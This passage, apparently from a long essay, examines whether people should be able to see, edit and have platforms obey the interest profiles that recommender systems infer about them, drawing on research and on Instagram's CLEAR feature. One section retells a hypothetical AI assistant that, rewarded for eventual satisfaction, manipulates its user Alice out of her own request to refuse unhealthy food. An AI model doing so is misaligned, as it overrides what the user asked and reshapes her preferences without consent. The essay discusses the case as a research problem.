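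Their proposed right would cover "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages reputation, or is likely to. It is also high-risk if it is a prediction or opinion that is hard to verify and someone uses it for an important decision, meaning one with legal or similarly significant effects. Before using such inferences at scale, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
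- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision in question
- whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

It would also have to disclose how far the inferences rely on stand-ins for sensitive traits, and whether they use connections people wouldn't expect. The duty applies only at scale, so that companies can still experiment. German credit-scoring rules from 2010, no longer in force, offer a precedent. They required scientifically sound methods and banned predictions based only on a person's address.

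After the company has drawn an inference, the person could contest it by objecting and supplying more information. If the company has wrongly recorded whether Jessie owns her home, she can prove the truth, and the company would presumably correct the record, since it wants accurate data too. But if it predicts that Jade will default on a loan within five years, nobody can prove the prediction wrong today. Jade can argue that the company used irrelevant data or missed something important, but the company may listen and still keep its prediction. Wachter and Mittelstadt intend this, because they want to leave companies free to decide how they evaluate people. They describe contesting as a way to learn how the company sees you and perhaps to change its mind.

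The proposal gives people a strong right to see what companies infer about them, including a right to reasons, and a right to be heard. Companies would have to make the changes people ask for only where a fact can settle the matter, and even that assumes companies want accurate data. The proposal also wouldn't cover much of Dana's profile. A prediction that she will reply to a clip is easy to verify and has no important consequences. The label "road rage" might qualify because it could embarrass her. An inference that she is short of money would be a better candidate if advertisers used it, since European data-protection authorities have cited ads that exploit financial difficulty as an example of a significant effect. Companies would probably invoke trade secrets against even these limited rights.

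One advantage of the proposal over the argument from autonomy is that it doesn't depend on any view of what Dana really wants. Jade is entitled to reasons whether or not she understands herself.

### Whether reflection deserves authority

The argument from autonomy gives special weight to what people endorse on reflection, but reflection also depends on circumstances. Lyngs and colleagues ask whether the most recent answer should count, or some average over the last day, week or year. An experiment retold by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, shows how hard it is to find a neutral moment. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. The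 workers' hunger when they chose affected the result, even though choosing a week ahead is about as calm as everyday decisions get.

A settings page may introduce its own distortion. When people judge how satisfied they are with their lives, they give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about, and someone editing a profile may likewise give too much weight to what is in it. Dana might delete twelve labels with good intentions and want nine of them back a few days later. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) concludes more generally, from decades of research on surveys and decisions, that asking people what they prefer helps to form the preference.

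These findings count against clicks at least as much, because a click also depends on hunger, mood and framing, and in a feed the platform chooses the framing. Lyngs and colleagues argue that some measures are better than others even though none is perfect, and they propose letting people choose how a system infers their preferences. One user might have it rely on their behaviour and occasionally check whether that is what they most want to be doing, while another might have it rely on what they regret. Dana could ask it to ignore everything she watches after eleven. This gives her control over the method as well as the entries, though her choice of method could also depend on when she makes it. The findings weaken the accuracy argument less, because evidence can be useful without being neutral.

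In *Nudge*, a book about steering people's choices without restricting them, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say a nudge should leave people better off, as judged by themselves. When people's choices are inconsistent, Thaler and Sunstein appeal to what those people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues make the deeper objection that this assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell, whose preferences we could read if we removed the shell.

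They doubt that people have underlying preferences to uncover. In one experiment, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The theory of rational choice doesn't make either price the correct one, even though the difference looks irrational. They also imagine Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is Joe without any limits on attention, information, reasoning or self-control. Joe sees the options as "the cake at the front" and "the fruit at the back", and SuperReasoner could reason perfectly and still see them that way. He might still choose by position, in which case his choice wouldn't show what Joe wanted all along.

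Identifying the inner agent with system 2, the reflective system, doesn't help. Infante and colleagues point out that system 2 evolved later than the automatic system and seems mainly to assist it, so there is no reason to expect system 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own. The two-system model of Dana's viewing faces this objection because it treats system 2's valuations as the ones that count.

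In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, a reply to Sunstein, Sugden (2017) makes this point with the example of Thomas, who has to decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor emphasises the benefits, Thomas agrees and thinks he is right. If he then reads a website about the risks on his way to the operating theatre, he may wish he had refused. We can't use Thomas's own judgement to decide which description he should have seen, because his judgement depends on the description.

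The objection is most damaging to a platform that tries to work out what its users would want if they were wiser, because such a platform needs the inner agent. Dana's right to edit doesn't depend on one, since she makes the edit herself, with all her moods and biases. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also defends reconstructing preferences, arguing that this can be done without an inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, which is roughly whether a person's attitudes fit together. The case for a right to edit doesn't require that argument to succeed.

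The critics also accept some cases. Infante and colleagues agree that people who pay more for identical energy because the tariffs are confusing have made a mistake by their own standards. Sunstein's *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'* (2017) separates people with clear prior preferences and people with self-control problems from people like Thomas, and Sugden accepts the standard for the first two groups. The second group includes a student who keeps drinking more than she wants to, and Dana, who wants to stop watching at half past eleven. Sugden doubts that such cases are common, and suggests counting how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. Over a year that could add up to a sizeable minority of users, depending on how many of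 the same people use the button repeatedly.

For everyone else, the third premise of the autonomy argument, that Dana knows which of her preferences is the real one, has to change because there may not be a real one. The new premise would have to be that she should decide which of her judgements governs her feed when they conflict. Experiments on mugs and snacks can't settle that claim, because it is about who has authority over her attention.

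### What reading the profile does to people

Seeing a label may also change the person it describes. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied ads that companies target at people based on what they do online. People who realise why they are getting such an ad can take it as a description of themselves. Across four studies, people adjusted their view of themselves to match the ad, which affected what they intended to buy and how they behaved in related matters. In one experiment, people felt more environmentally conscious after receiving a targeted ad for a "green" product (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*). Similarly, donors are more likely to give again if someone calls them charitable, an older finding mentioned in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too*.

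If an ad can do this by implication, a page with the words "road rage" on it might do it more strongly. After reading it, Dana could conclude that she is an angry person and start watching what an angry person would watch, which would make the profile more accurate.

*Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) tested whether unflattering ads have the same effect. Petro split 120 participants into five groups, probably about 24 in each, and found some support for a temporary change in how people saw themselves. The evidence is weak and doesn't show whether the change lasts.

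The effect in the four studies appeared only when the targeting was at least moderately accurate, which suggests that people dismiss labels that are plainly wrong. But Petro describes a 2018 study in which many people who saw incorrect interests in their advertising profiles tried to justify them instead of concluding that the algorithm was wrong. This is a problem for the argument from accuracy, because someone who explains away a mistake will not correct it.

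Hiding the profile wouldn't remove the problem, since the ads affected people who never saw a profile. Dana can guess how the system describes her from a feed full of road rage. A profile page can at least give her a button to delete the description, which an ad doesn't. It would be worth testing whether the button weakens the effect before a law requires companies to show everyone their labels. In the meantime, the risk is a reason to let people choose whether to look, to describe behaviour ("watched 40 driving clips in May") instead of character, and to let people change any profile they can read.

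### Who else might read it

A right to see her profile could create the embarrassing document it was meant to protect Dana from, because the company would have to put the profile into words. Her partner could learn a good deal in ten seconds from "watches confrontational driving videos late at night", though nothing from a vector. An employer could ask to see the page during a job interview. A thief who got into her account would find a summary that would otherwise take a large log and some skill to produce.

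Passwords help against the thief, but less against a partner who knows them, and not at all against an employer Dana feels unable to refuse. A better reply is to limit what the company has to write down. It could produce the description only when Dana asks, leave out sensitive topics unless she requests them separately, and delete the text afterwards. Wachter and Mittelstadt suggest testing whether an inference's harm to privacy is in proportion to its benefit, and the same test could apply to turning a vector into sentences.

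The danger also gives Dana a reason to want more than a right to see the inference. The company and its staff may be able to read it whether or not she can, and so may anyone who steals the company's data. If she deletes the label and the company merely hides it from her, they keep whatever access they had. Deletion protects her only if the company stops storing the inference and doesn't make it again.

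### Preferences that the system helped to form

Suppose Dana never objects. After a year of watching road-rage clips, she reads her profile, finds the label, and says she loves these videos. Under the argument from protection, the change in her is something to guard against. But she now endorses that change, and under the argument from autonomy, the platform should respect what she endorses.

Carroll and colleagues describe the same conflict with an AI assistant. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her eventual satisfaction, and soothing her worries produces more satisfaction than nagging her about vegetables. In the end she eats badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

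We have to choose which version of Alice judges whether the assistant did well. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing and find that each one either permits influence that people would reasonably object to or is too cautious to be useful. The table shows the results of four of them for Bob.

| Who judges the outcome | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each moment | Convert him, if the total covers more than two steps |
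| Bob as he is at the end | Convert him, even if there is only one step |
| Bob as he was at the start | Leave him alone, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, pull him back whenever he changes his mind |
| Every possible Bob, each of whom must do at least as well as with no system | Nothing |

If we judge a system's influence by the preferences a person ends up with, the system has what Carroll and colleagues call "carte blanche" for influence, because the person no longer holds the preferences that might have made them object. But using their original preferences as the standard prevents growth. If Dana had written her profile at sixteen and the platform had followed it ever since, she would never have found woodworking.

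Kanwal and Tran nevertheless make later endorsement one of their requirements. A person's dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by the preferences they hold at the end, must stay below a set tolerance. A converted Bob would pass, so they add other limits. The system must not increase factual error in the beliefs behind a person's preferences, which would rule out many conspiracy theories. It also must not move those preferences too far, in any single step or in total, from what they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.

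These limits work better for Bob than for Dana. Road-rage clips don't have to teach her anything false, so applying the limits to her depends on a baseline of what she would have liked without the feed, which nobody knows. A company could estimate the average effect by withholding the clips from a random group of users, but it still wouldn't know how much Dana in particular had changed. People can also disagree about which baseline is right. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor, and admit that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate for someone whose existing path involves addiction.

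A right to see could help here if the profile included its own history. Suppose Dana could see that "road rage" first appeared in her profile in March, after the feed had shown her sixty such clips that she hadn't looked for. She might decide that the platform had created the interest. Or she might decide that she likes the clips anyway, as people come to like music that a friend keeps playing, and then it is hard to see whom removing the label would serve. The argument from protection supports letting her see the change early, while she can still object to it.

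### How far each right gets

The right to see the profile withstands the objections best. Accuracy, protection and accountability all support it, and none of these reasons requires Dana to have a true self or a settled view. The strongest objections to it, about labels and about other readers, are mainly reasons to change how and when the company shows the profile.

A right to edit is also defensible if it requires the company to consider each edit as evidence. Even if Dana's corrections are moody, aspirational or made for show, they can give the system information that her clicks don't. But this is a modest right, because a company can consider an edit and change nothing.

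The argument for a right to have edits obeyed needs at least three more premises. The first is that Dana has authority over her feed even when she may be wrong about herself. The second is a rule for choosing between conflicting edits, since obeying the latest would favour her tap at one in the morning, while obeying the earliest would prevent her from changing her mind. The third is a reason the company must comply, given that even Wachter and Mittelstadt would let it keep a judgement that someone has contested. A practical worry is that controls make users responsible for fixing what the company built.

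These premises are easiest to accept when the edit is a request to stop showing something. If Dana asks a platform to stop showing her road rage content, it doesn't have to produce anything new and still has plenty of other content to show her. She can withdraw the request, and a short delay before the withdrawal takes effect would protect the request from a late-night impulse. Sugden's exception for self-control problems also covers her, provided she says she has such a problem.

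## Research systems with profiles that people can read and rewrite

A platform can honour Dana's request to stop showing road rage only if its ranking depends on something she can change. Researchers have built systems that allow this since the 1990s, and the recent ones describe the user in ordinary sentences. In tests, these are better at following requests for more of something than requests for less. This weakness matters because people have the best claim to be obeyed when they ask a platform to stop showing them something.

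### From scrutable user models to a profile in plain text

The idea of a scrutable user model owes much to Judy Kay, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney. In *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, Kay (2001) imagined Jane, who wonders why her personalised electronic newspaper offers her a story about a Flipper film. Kay thought Jane should be able to look up the relevant interest in her user model, along with the evidence for it, such as the animal films she rated highly or ordered online. Kay's own software recorded where each piece of information came from so that it could answer such questions. Kay wanted this mainly so that users could feel in control.

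Giving people that control proved harder than expected. *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization* describes Tutor, an online course from Sydney that adapted its pages to each student's answers to a few questions. Of the 113 students who registered for the first version, 29% explored how it adapted, and roughly nine of those who did checked what it had added or left out. The researchers redesigned it twice and had five people try the result. Three needed help to find the link that explained a page's adaptation, and one couldn't work out how to reach the profile. The researchers concluded that it is "quite difficult to support scrutability", even though this profile held only eight answers.

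Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, proposed something more radical. A short text would be the whole user model, and the system would rank items from that text alone. It would work like this:

1. The system collects a person's history, such as ratings, reviews and viewing times.
2. A language model summarises the history in a few sentences.
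3. A second model scores each item by how well it fits the summary, and the system ranks the items by score.
4. The person reads the summary and changes whatever is wrong or out of date.
5. The second model scores the items again from the new text.

In their made-up example, a viewer liked *The Shawshank Redemption* and *Star Trek* and disliked *The Hangover*. The first summary describes the viewer as someone who likes prison films and dislikes romantic comedies, and the recommendations include *The Green Mile* and *Felon*. The viewer then explains that they dislike drunken behaviour and young people's antics but would welcome more refined romantic comedies, and the new list includes *Roman Holiday*. The ratings alone couldn't have shown which feature of *The Hangover* put the viewer off.

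If the system ranks from the text alone, no hidden vector could keep road rage in Dana's feed after she deletes the label, and she could read all the information about her that the ranking uses. But the text has to be short enough for her to check, so it will leave out much of what a vector could hold. The company would also have to keep a record of her deletion, or the next summary it generates from the same history could bring road rage back.

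### Accurate predictions that hardly respond to edits

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) built a version of this design in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*. They picked out the five features, such as a hotel's pool, that mattered most in each person's reviews, and gave a language model five reviews for each feature. The model wrote a profile of at most 200 tokens, or about 150 words. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to predict the person's star rating for an item from only the profile and the item's title.

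The predictions were nearly as good as those of standard vector-based methods. On Amazon film and television reviews, the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, was about 0.94 stars, compared with 0.925 for a common vector method. The average error was slightly smaller than that method's (0.68 against 0.69). Five master's students judged about nine in ten profiles relevant to the reviews they were based on, but these were strangers' profiles, and the people described might not have agreed.

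To test edits, Ramos and colleagues took 200 profiles that expressed no view on a feature and had a language model add that the user liked it. For every feature they tried, items with that feature then took up more of the top ten recommendations. They had less success with dislikes, because most reviews in the data were positive, so the model was trained on few negative preferences.

In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (September 2026), Mamie and van den Bergh confirmed the accuracy results but found a problem with the edits. They wrote a profile of someone who likes romantic comedies, a second version that adds action and thrillers, and a third in which the person's favourite genre is crime. For each version, the model predicted ratings for 330 films, 110 from each genre. The table shows how many stars the average prediction moved from the one for the original profile.

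| Films | Profile adds action | Profile switches to crime |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | +0.186 | +0.059 |
| Action | +0.195 | +0.066 |
| Crime | +0.204 | +0.086 |

Both edits raised the predictions for all three genres by about the same amount, so the order of the films barely changed. After the switch to crime, crime films went from 28% to 30% of the top 50. The model had learned something close to this:

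predicted rating = a(profile) + b(item)

Here a is how generously the person tends to rate and b is how highly people tend to rate the item. Editing the profile changes a, which shifts the predicted rating of every film by the same amount. Moving crime films above romances requires a third term for how well the profile suits the film. That term explained only 4% of the variation in predictions when the model was given titles, and 16% when it was also given descriptions.

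Mamie and van den Bergh blame the training objective, which was to predict the ratings people had given. People review things they have chosen, so the training data had no examples of films that were wrong for a person, and the model could do well at this task without learning who likes what. The usual accuracy tests don't reveal this, because they only measure how well the model orders items the person had already chosen. In a harder test, the model had to find one film a person had liked among 99 they had never reviewed. On average, it placed the film at the 54th percentile using titles and the 51st using descriptions, where guessing gives 50. Sorting by popularity gives 70, and a vector method trained to rank items reaches 81.

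The editing test used a single invented profile, so it doesn't overturn the result from 200 edited profiles. But the harder test also covered 200 users, and it suggests that the predictions reflected little personal taste that an edit could change. Mamie and van den Bergh conclude that users can steer this system by editing their profiles, which is more than their results support. They expect that training the model to rank items, with unchosen items as counterexamples, would help.

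This failure matters for the right to have an edit obeyed, because Dana could read the entire profile, rewrite it and see her predicted ratings change, yet still get the same feed. To check whether edits work, a regulator would have to compare the order of items before and after an edit.

### Why "less of this" is harder than "more of this"

In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for 94 topics, made up of 19 film genres and 75 content warnings such as "the dog dies". For each topic, they took ten users' profiles, added a sentence asking for more or less of the topic, and had a language model rank 100 films, half of which involved it. They measured how likely a film with the topic was to rank above a film without it. The table shows the change in that probability, in percentage points.

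| Topics | Asked for more | Asked for less |
|---|---|---|
| Genres | +11.0 | −6.5 |
| Content warnings | +3.2 | −1.7 |
| All topics | +4.8 | −2.7 |
| All topics, with each film labelled | +13.0 | −16.8 |

Requests for more worked for 89 of the 94 topics and requests for less worked for 76, but the effects were small. Asking to avoid films in which the dog dies changed the probability by about a tenth of a point. The model had mostly failed because it didn't know which films involved the topic. When Zhou and colleagues added that information to each film's description, requests for less became about six times as effective (last row). This was a small model from 2024. A larger one would know more about famous films but not about a clip posted an hour ago, so a platform would have to examine the clip itself.

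Another method turns the profile and each film description into vectors and ranks the films by how close their vectors are to the profile's. With this method, asking for less of a topic gave people 4.7 points more of it. A sentence like "no road rage" still mentions road rage, so it moves the profile closer to road-rage clips. Dana would do better to delete every mention of the topic than to forbid it. Even with the language model, rewriting the whole profile worked better than adding a sentence, perhaps because it left no conflicting statements, but it would also take more effort.

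In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (July 2026), Öncel, Jeong and colleagues present a system in which one model describes each item from its picture, sound or trailer, without seeing its title. A language model then summarises the descriptions of everything a person has bought, played or watched. The system turns this summary into a vector, which is trained to match the one a conventional recommender computes for the same person, so that the recommender's scoring method can use it.

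Edits to these summaries changed the rankings. When the researchers had a language model remove a film genre from a profile, that genre's share of the top twenty fell, and adding a genre raised its share. Drama's share was hard to change because about half the films in the catalogue count as drama. Changing "enjoys horror" to "dislikes horror" reliably reduced horror's share only after the researchers trained the system on summaries that included dislikes, which they took from ratings of two stars or lower. Their clothing and music data had no such ratings, since a purchase or a play records only what someone chose.

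The readable profile also made recommendations less accurate. On a standard ranking measure, the system scored about 3–6% lower than seven conventional recommenders for films, 3–18% lower for clothes and 9–32% lower for music. Öncel and colleagues say that performance does not deteriorate significantly, which is fair for films but not for music. The system can recover some accuracy by using a vector instead of the text for people whose history it knows, and switching back to the text when someone edits it. But then the profile Dana reads wouldn't determine how her feed is ranked until she edited it, which would defeat much of the purpose of ranking from the text alone.

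### CTRL-Rec: adding a request to an existing ranking

Carroll and colleagues keep the conventional recommender and its hidden vectors. Their system, CTRL-Rec, adds w_control · v(u, i, r) to each item's score, where v is the item's estimated match with the user's written request. Suppose item A has a base score of 0.8 and a request match of 0.1, and item B has 0.5 and 0.9. B overtakes A when

0.5 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.1w

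which means that w has to be greater than 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

Carroll and colleagues combined ranks instead of raw scores, and they suspect that this worked better because the two sets of scores were spread out very differently. If A is 1st for engagement and 900th for the request, and B is 30th and 5th, then B ranks higher overall once the request gets more than about 3% of the weight. The same weight can therefore have very different effects depending on how a company combines the two measures, so a rule that only required companies to give requests some weight would guarantee users very little.

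The difficult part is computing v quickly. A language model could judge every item against every request, but a platform may have billions of items. Instead, Carroll and colleagues had one language model write requests that film viewers might make and another score how well films matched them, which produced 220,000 examples. They used these to train two smaller models, f and g, so that

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r)ᵀ g(i)

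Here f turns the user and the request into one vector, g turns the item into another, and the system multiplies the two as a conventional recommender does. Training these small models to imitate the large one is called distillation. The platform can compute g for all its items in advance, so a new request needs only one run of f and some multiplication. This makes the method fast enough to use when the system first gathers candidates, before it ranks them. That matters to Dana because reordering 1,700 candidate posts can't show her woodworking if none of them is about woodworking.

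Carroll and colleagues tested the system with 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people rate films. Each person spent eight minutes looking for films using genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus written requests. With written requests, average ratings on a seven-point scale rose from 3.2 to 6.2 for ease of expressing preferences, from 4.4 to 5.4 for control, and from 4.9 to 5.7 for satisfaction. The share of recommended films that people had already seen fell from 15% to 5%.

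The study found no significant change in engagement, but it measured engagement by how often people pressed a button marked "Interested", which is closer to a stated preference than to a record of what they watched. With 19 film enthusiasts as participants, it could also have missed a moderate drop in engagement. The study set w_control at 0.995. If that was the request's share of the combined ranking, as the paper's description suggests, the study mostly tested what happens when a system does what people ask, and is weaker evidence about the compromise a company would probably choose.

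### Editing, interviews and reflection while scrolling

Even if a system follows edits perfectly, users must still notice what is wrong with their summary and find words for it. In the tests of text profiles described above, researchers or language models wrote the edits, so the results don't show what people would change in their own profiles, or whether they would be happy with the changes a week later. Researchers have tried two ways of giving people more help.

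The first is an interview. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to describe a feed they would like on the social network Bluesky. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its topics, and the qualities they wanted in posts, and said how much each preference mattered. The other half got written instructions to think about the same things and wrote a second description themselves. Software used 20,000 real posts to build two feeds for each person, one based on each description, and the participants rated the top twenty posts in each feed.

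Among people who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their first description, and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the other feed. Written instructions alone made no reliable difference. The interview seems to have helped by raising questions people hadn't thought of. For example, one participant had asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was.

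The interview may also have changed what people wanted. People who were interviewed rated even the feed from their first description lower than the other group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made people more exacting. One participant wrote two sentences asking for reliable, unbiased news and ended up with a page of rules, including a penalty for excessive emojis. They may well have agreed with that rule, but they hadn't asked for it. Some participants found their new feeds repetitive, and one got fewer posts about *Star Wars* because the added preferences had diluted the main one. Each participant had only one session of about forty minutes, so the study can't show whether people kept wanting what they had asked for.

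Compass (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) is a browser extension that asks people about their preferences while they scroll through YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to create an "Avoid" preference for video games. It also asks whether borderline videos fit a preference, and occasionally summarises what the person has been watching. In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version with the same kinds of preferences on a separate page, which they had to remember to open. Each person had up to five half-hour sessions.

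Compass users refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, while the other seven people made one refinement between them. One of those seven forgot that the system existed. Videos matching something people had asked to see more of made up about 49% of Compass feeds and 59% of viewing time, compared with 20% and 21% in the other group. Some of the difference in viewing time was inevitable because Compass feeds contained more of these videos. But the videos took up a larger share of Compass users' viewing time than of their feeds, which suggests that people weren't just stating respectable preferences and then skipping the results. Compass made no significant difference for "Avoid" preferences, probably because both versions automatically removed matching videos.

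Barua and colleagues recruited a very small sample through personal connections and word of mouth, mostly seeking users aged 18 to 24. Participants rated their time as better spent with Compass, but the difference was not significant.

An afternoon interview would reach Dana when she is calm, but she might not think of road rage, because by day she scrolls past it. Compass would ask her at midnight, with the clip in front of her. That might be the best moment to ask if she had just watched five such clips and disliked the sixth, but the worst if she had liked it, because she could end up with a stated preference for more road rage. Compass's summaries would give her a chance to reconsider, especially if they appeared the next day.

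Compass also has to work around YouTube's recommender. To get someone more of what they asked for, it plays and likes matching videos in a background tab, so that the recommender will infer an interest from activity that wasn't the person's. When that is too slow, it inserts videos directly into the page. An outside tool has few other options, because only the platform can change how its ranking treats a stated preference, as Meta has begun to do on Instagram.

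## Instagram's Your Algorithm

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature shows people a list of topics that Instagram has inferred they like and lets them edit it. In October 2026, engineers at Meta, which owns Instagram, published a paper on the system behind the feature, reporting how often people find the list accurate and how often an edit changes what they see. These figures come from people using a commercial feed, whereas most earlier studies of editable profiles relied on film ratings, simulated edits or a few volunteers.

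### What people see and can change

People open the list from an icon of two lines with hearts in the corner of Reels, Instagram's feed of short videos. According to Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025), they see an AI-written summary of their main interests and can choose topics to see more or less of. PhilSTAR Life gives "Pet parenting" and "Relationship humor" as example topics. People can also type in new topics or share the list with their followers.

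Instagram began testing the feature in October 2025 (Social Media Today, 2026) and launched it for Reels in the United States on 10 December. It extended the feature to Explore, a page of suggested posts, in April 2026 and to the main feed on 10 June. An edit in one of these places applies to all three. When Instagram recommends a post in the feed because of an interest on the list, it adds a label such as "From Running", which people can tap to change their preferences.

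The feature opened to English-language users worldwide in January 2026. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding", and soon afterwards the first clip in Reels carried that label but showed freestyle skiing. A request for fewer "ads" produced an error message, but Instagram accepted "sponsored content". In June, Engadget's *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* (2026) reported that a request for "posts from people I follow" also failed, because the feature accepts only topics. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, said the company was working on requests for people, moods and types of content.

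Dana could therefore ask for less road rage, but she couldn't ask Instagram to ignore whatever she watches after eleven, or use the list to say she wants to stop at half past eleven. Meta's *User Control* lists a daily time reminder and a sleep mode that silences notifications, but these are separate settings.

Many users instead want Instagram to show them the accounts they follow. The most popular comments asked for this when Mosseri showed new designs for the feature in June, according to The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026). Instagram has a separate feed for that, in date order and without recommendations. From December 2026, American teenagers, or parents supervising their accounts, can make it the default (Hutchinson, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, 2026). Meta agreed to this when it settled a lawsuit by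 state attorneys general over harm to young people. Choosing this feed stops Instagram from using someone's profile to order what they see there, but doesn't correct the profile.

### How Instagram infers an interest

Meta's name for the system behind Your Algorithm is CLEAR. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how it builds the list.

First, a language model reads a selection of the person's recent activity and proposes interests. The selection favours a range of topics, so that a recent burst of activity on one topic doesn't hide the person's other interests. Meta trained a small model to do this and tested it against lists that users had checked and completed. About 81% of the first ten interests it proposed were on those lists, compared with 57% for Meta's previous model and 80% for Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini did better when the test covered every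 interest a model proposed, but in a separate comparison it cost about 216 times as much to run.

Next, the system checks each proposed interest against the person's own history, a step the engineers call grounding. It uses a kind of map on which posts sit close together if the same people tend to engage with them. The system finds the place on the map that fits the phrase "road rage" and looks for nearby posts that Dana has watched or liked. It also looks for matches in the posts' content. If it finds fewer than three supporting events, it drops the interest.

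This threshold makes the list more accurate but less complete. Guo and colleagues measured both effects against reference profiles written by a language model. Compared with using no check, requiring three supporting events raised the share of kept interests that matched the reference from 69.9% to 77.4%, but lowered the share of reference interests that the system kept from 46.2% to 28.7%.

Finally, the system removes duplicates and anything that breaks Meta's content policies, ranks the rest, and shows people the highest-ranked interests. It recognises some duplicates by their shared evidence. If the same few videos support both "bad drivers" and "road rage", the two phrases probably describe one interest for Dana, even if they describe separate interests for someone else.

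Grounding is a good defence against a language model that makes things up, but it doesn't solve the problem of Dana's midnight viewing, because it can only establish that she watched the clips. Someone who has watched sixty of them against her better judgement has given the system twenty times the evidence it requires.

### Interests that people rejected

Meta asked 393 people to judge the interests on their own lists. Participants gave 7,261 ratings, about 18 each, and rated about 88.5% of the interests accurate. The remaining 11.5% is about 835 rejections, or roughly two per person. Guo and colleagues also report people's reasons for rejecting an interest as percentages, which the table converts into approximate counts by assuming that the reasons cover all 835 rejections.

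| Reason for rejecting the interest | Share of rejections | Approximate number | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed such content without personal interest | 41% | 340 | 4.7% |
| The interest was transient | 29% | 240 | 3.3% |
| No personal interest | 21% | 175 | 2.4% |
| Other | 9% | 75 | 1.0% |

The first row is a direct count of revealed preferences that people did not endorse. In about 340 cases, people had watched something, the system had concluded that they were interested in it, and they said they weren't. The Twitter audit found a similar gap by asking about individual tweets, while people here judged the general conclusions that a company had drawn about them and was using to choose their videos.

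The second row is different because the system may have been right at the time. Someone who spent March choosing a sofa may have wanted every sofa video they got and been sick of them by May. Giving recent activity more weight would help with that, but not with the first row, where the person was never interested, even in the videos they watched recently.

The first row accounts for only one rating in 21, which a defender of behavioural data could cite in its favour. But people rated only the interests that had passed grounding and ranked high enough to appear, so the interests that Instagram infers on weaker evidence are probably less accurate. People were also asked whether the interests were accurate, not whether they endorsed them. Dana might look at "road rage", remember last night, and rate it accurate. Frankfurt's unwilling addict would likewise agree that he craves the drug. Some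 of the 88.5% may be interests that people recognise in themselves but would rather Instagram didn't encourage.

The count could also be wrong in the other direction. Some people may have rejected a label because it embarrassed them, and "I only watched it" is an easy excuse to give. The ratings also don't show how much viewing each interest accounts for, so one unwanted interest on a list of eighteen might take up a minute a week or most of every night.

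### How an edit reaches the feed

CLEAR stores people's edits separately from the model's inferences. If the two conflict, the edit takes precedence. An inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it fades, but an edit stays until the person changes it. If Dana bans "road rage" and later watches a road rage clip from a friend, the topic won't return to her list.

An interest that Dana adds herself needs no supporting events, though Meta's content rules still apply to it. Several mechanisms then work to get it into her feed:

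1. The system searches for matching videos. It uses the words of the interest, its place on the map, a generative model and, if there are any, related videos that Dana has already engaged with.
2. Another model checks whether each video is really about the topic, and the ones that pass join the ordinary candidates.
3. The ranking gives videos on a newly added interest a temporary bonus, because the main model has little evidence yet that Dana will react to them.
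4. The system can reserve a few of the top positions for them.
5. A counter tracks how much of each interest she has seen lately, so that the system can hold back a topic that is flooding the feed or look for more of one that has faded.

The third step shows that Meta treats an edit as an instruction at first and later as something closer to a hypothesis, which the user's behaviour can confirm or refute. Guo and colleagues expect the main recommender to learn about Dana's new interest from her reactions to the first videos, making the bonus unnecessary. After an initial period, an interest appears to keep some of its dedicated supply only if she has viewed enough of it recently. If she adds "world news" because it seems respectable and then skips all of it, the topic will stay on her list but could largely disappear from her feed. That seems sensible for world news, but less so for someone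 who adds "learn Spanish" because they keep putting it off.

In Meta's measurements, the average user got at least one matching video for 79.6% of the interests they added, on the day they added them. This counts only users who went on to watch more than ten videos. Instagram's own system determines which videos match, so lenient matching would inflate the figure. Meta also used a separate AI model to review a sample of the videos people saw, and it classified 87.2% of them as on topic, which the Engadget reporter's skiing clip would not have been. The model's classifications had agreed with those of human judges on 93–98% of a small test set.

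To measure how much of this delivery the edits caused, Meta randomly assigned users to five groups. The first kept the full system, the second lost the ranking bonus, and each later group lost one more part than the group before it.

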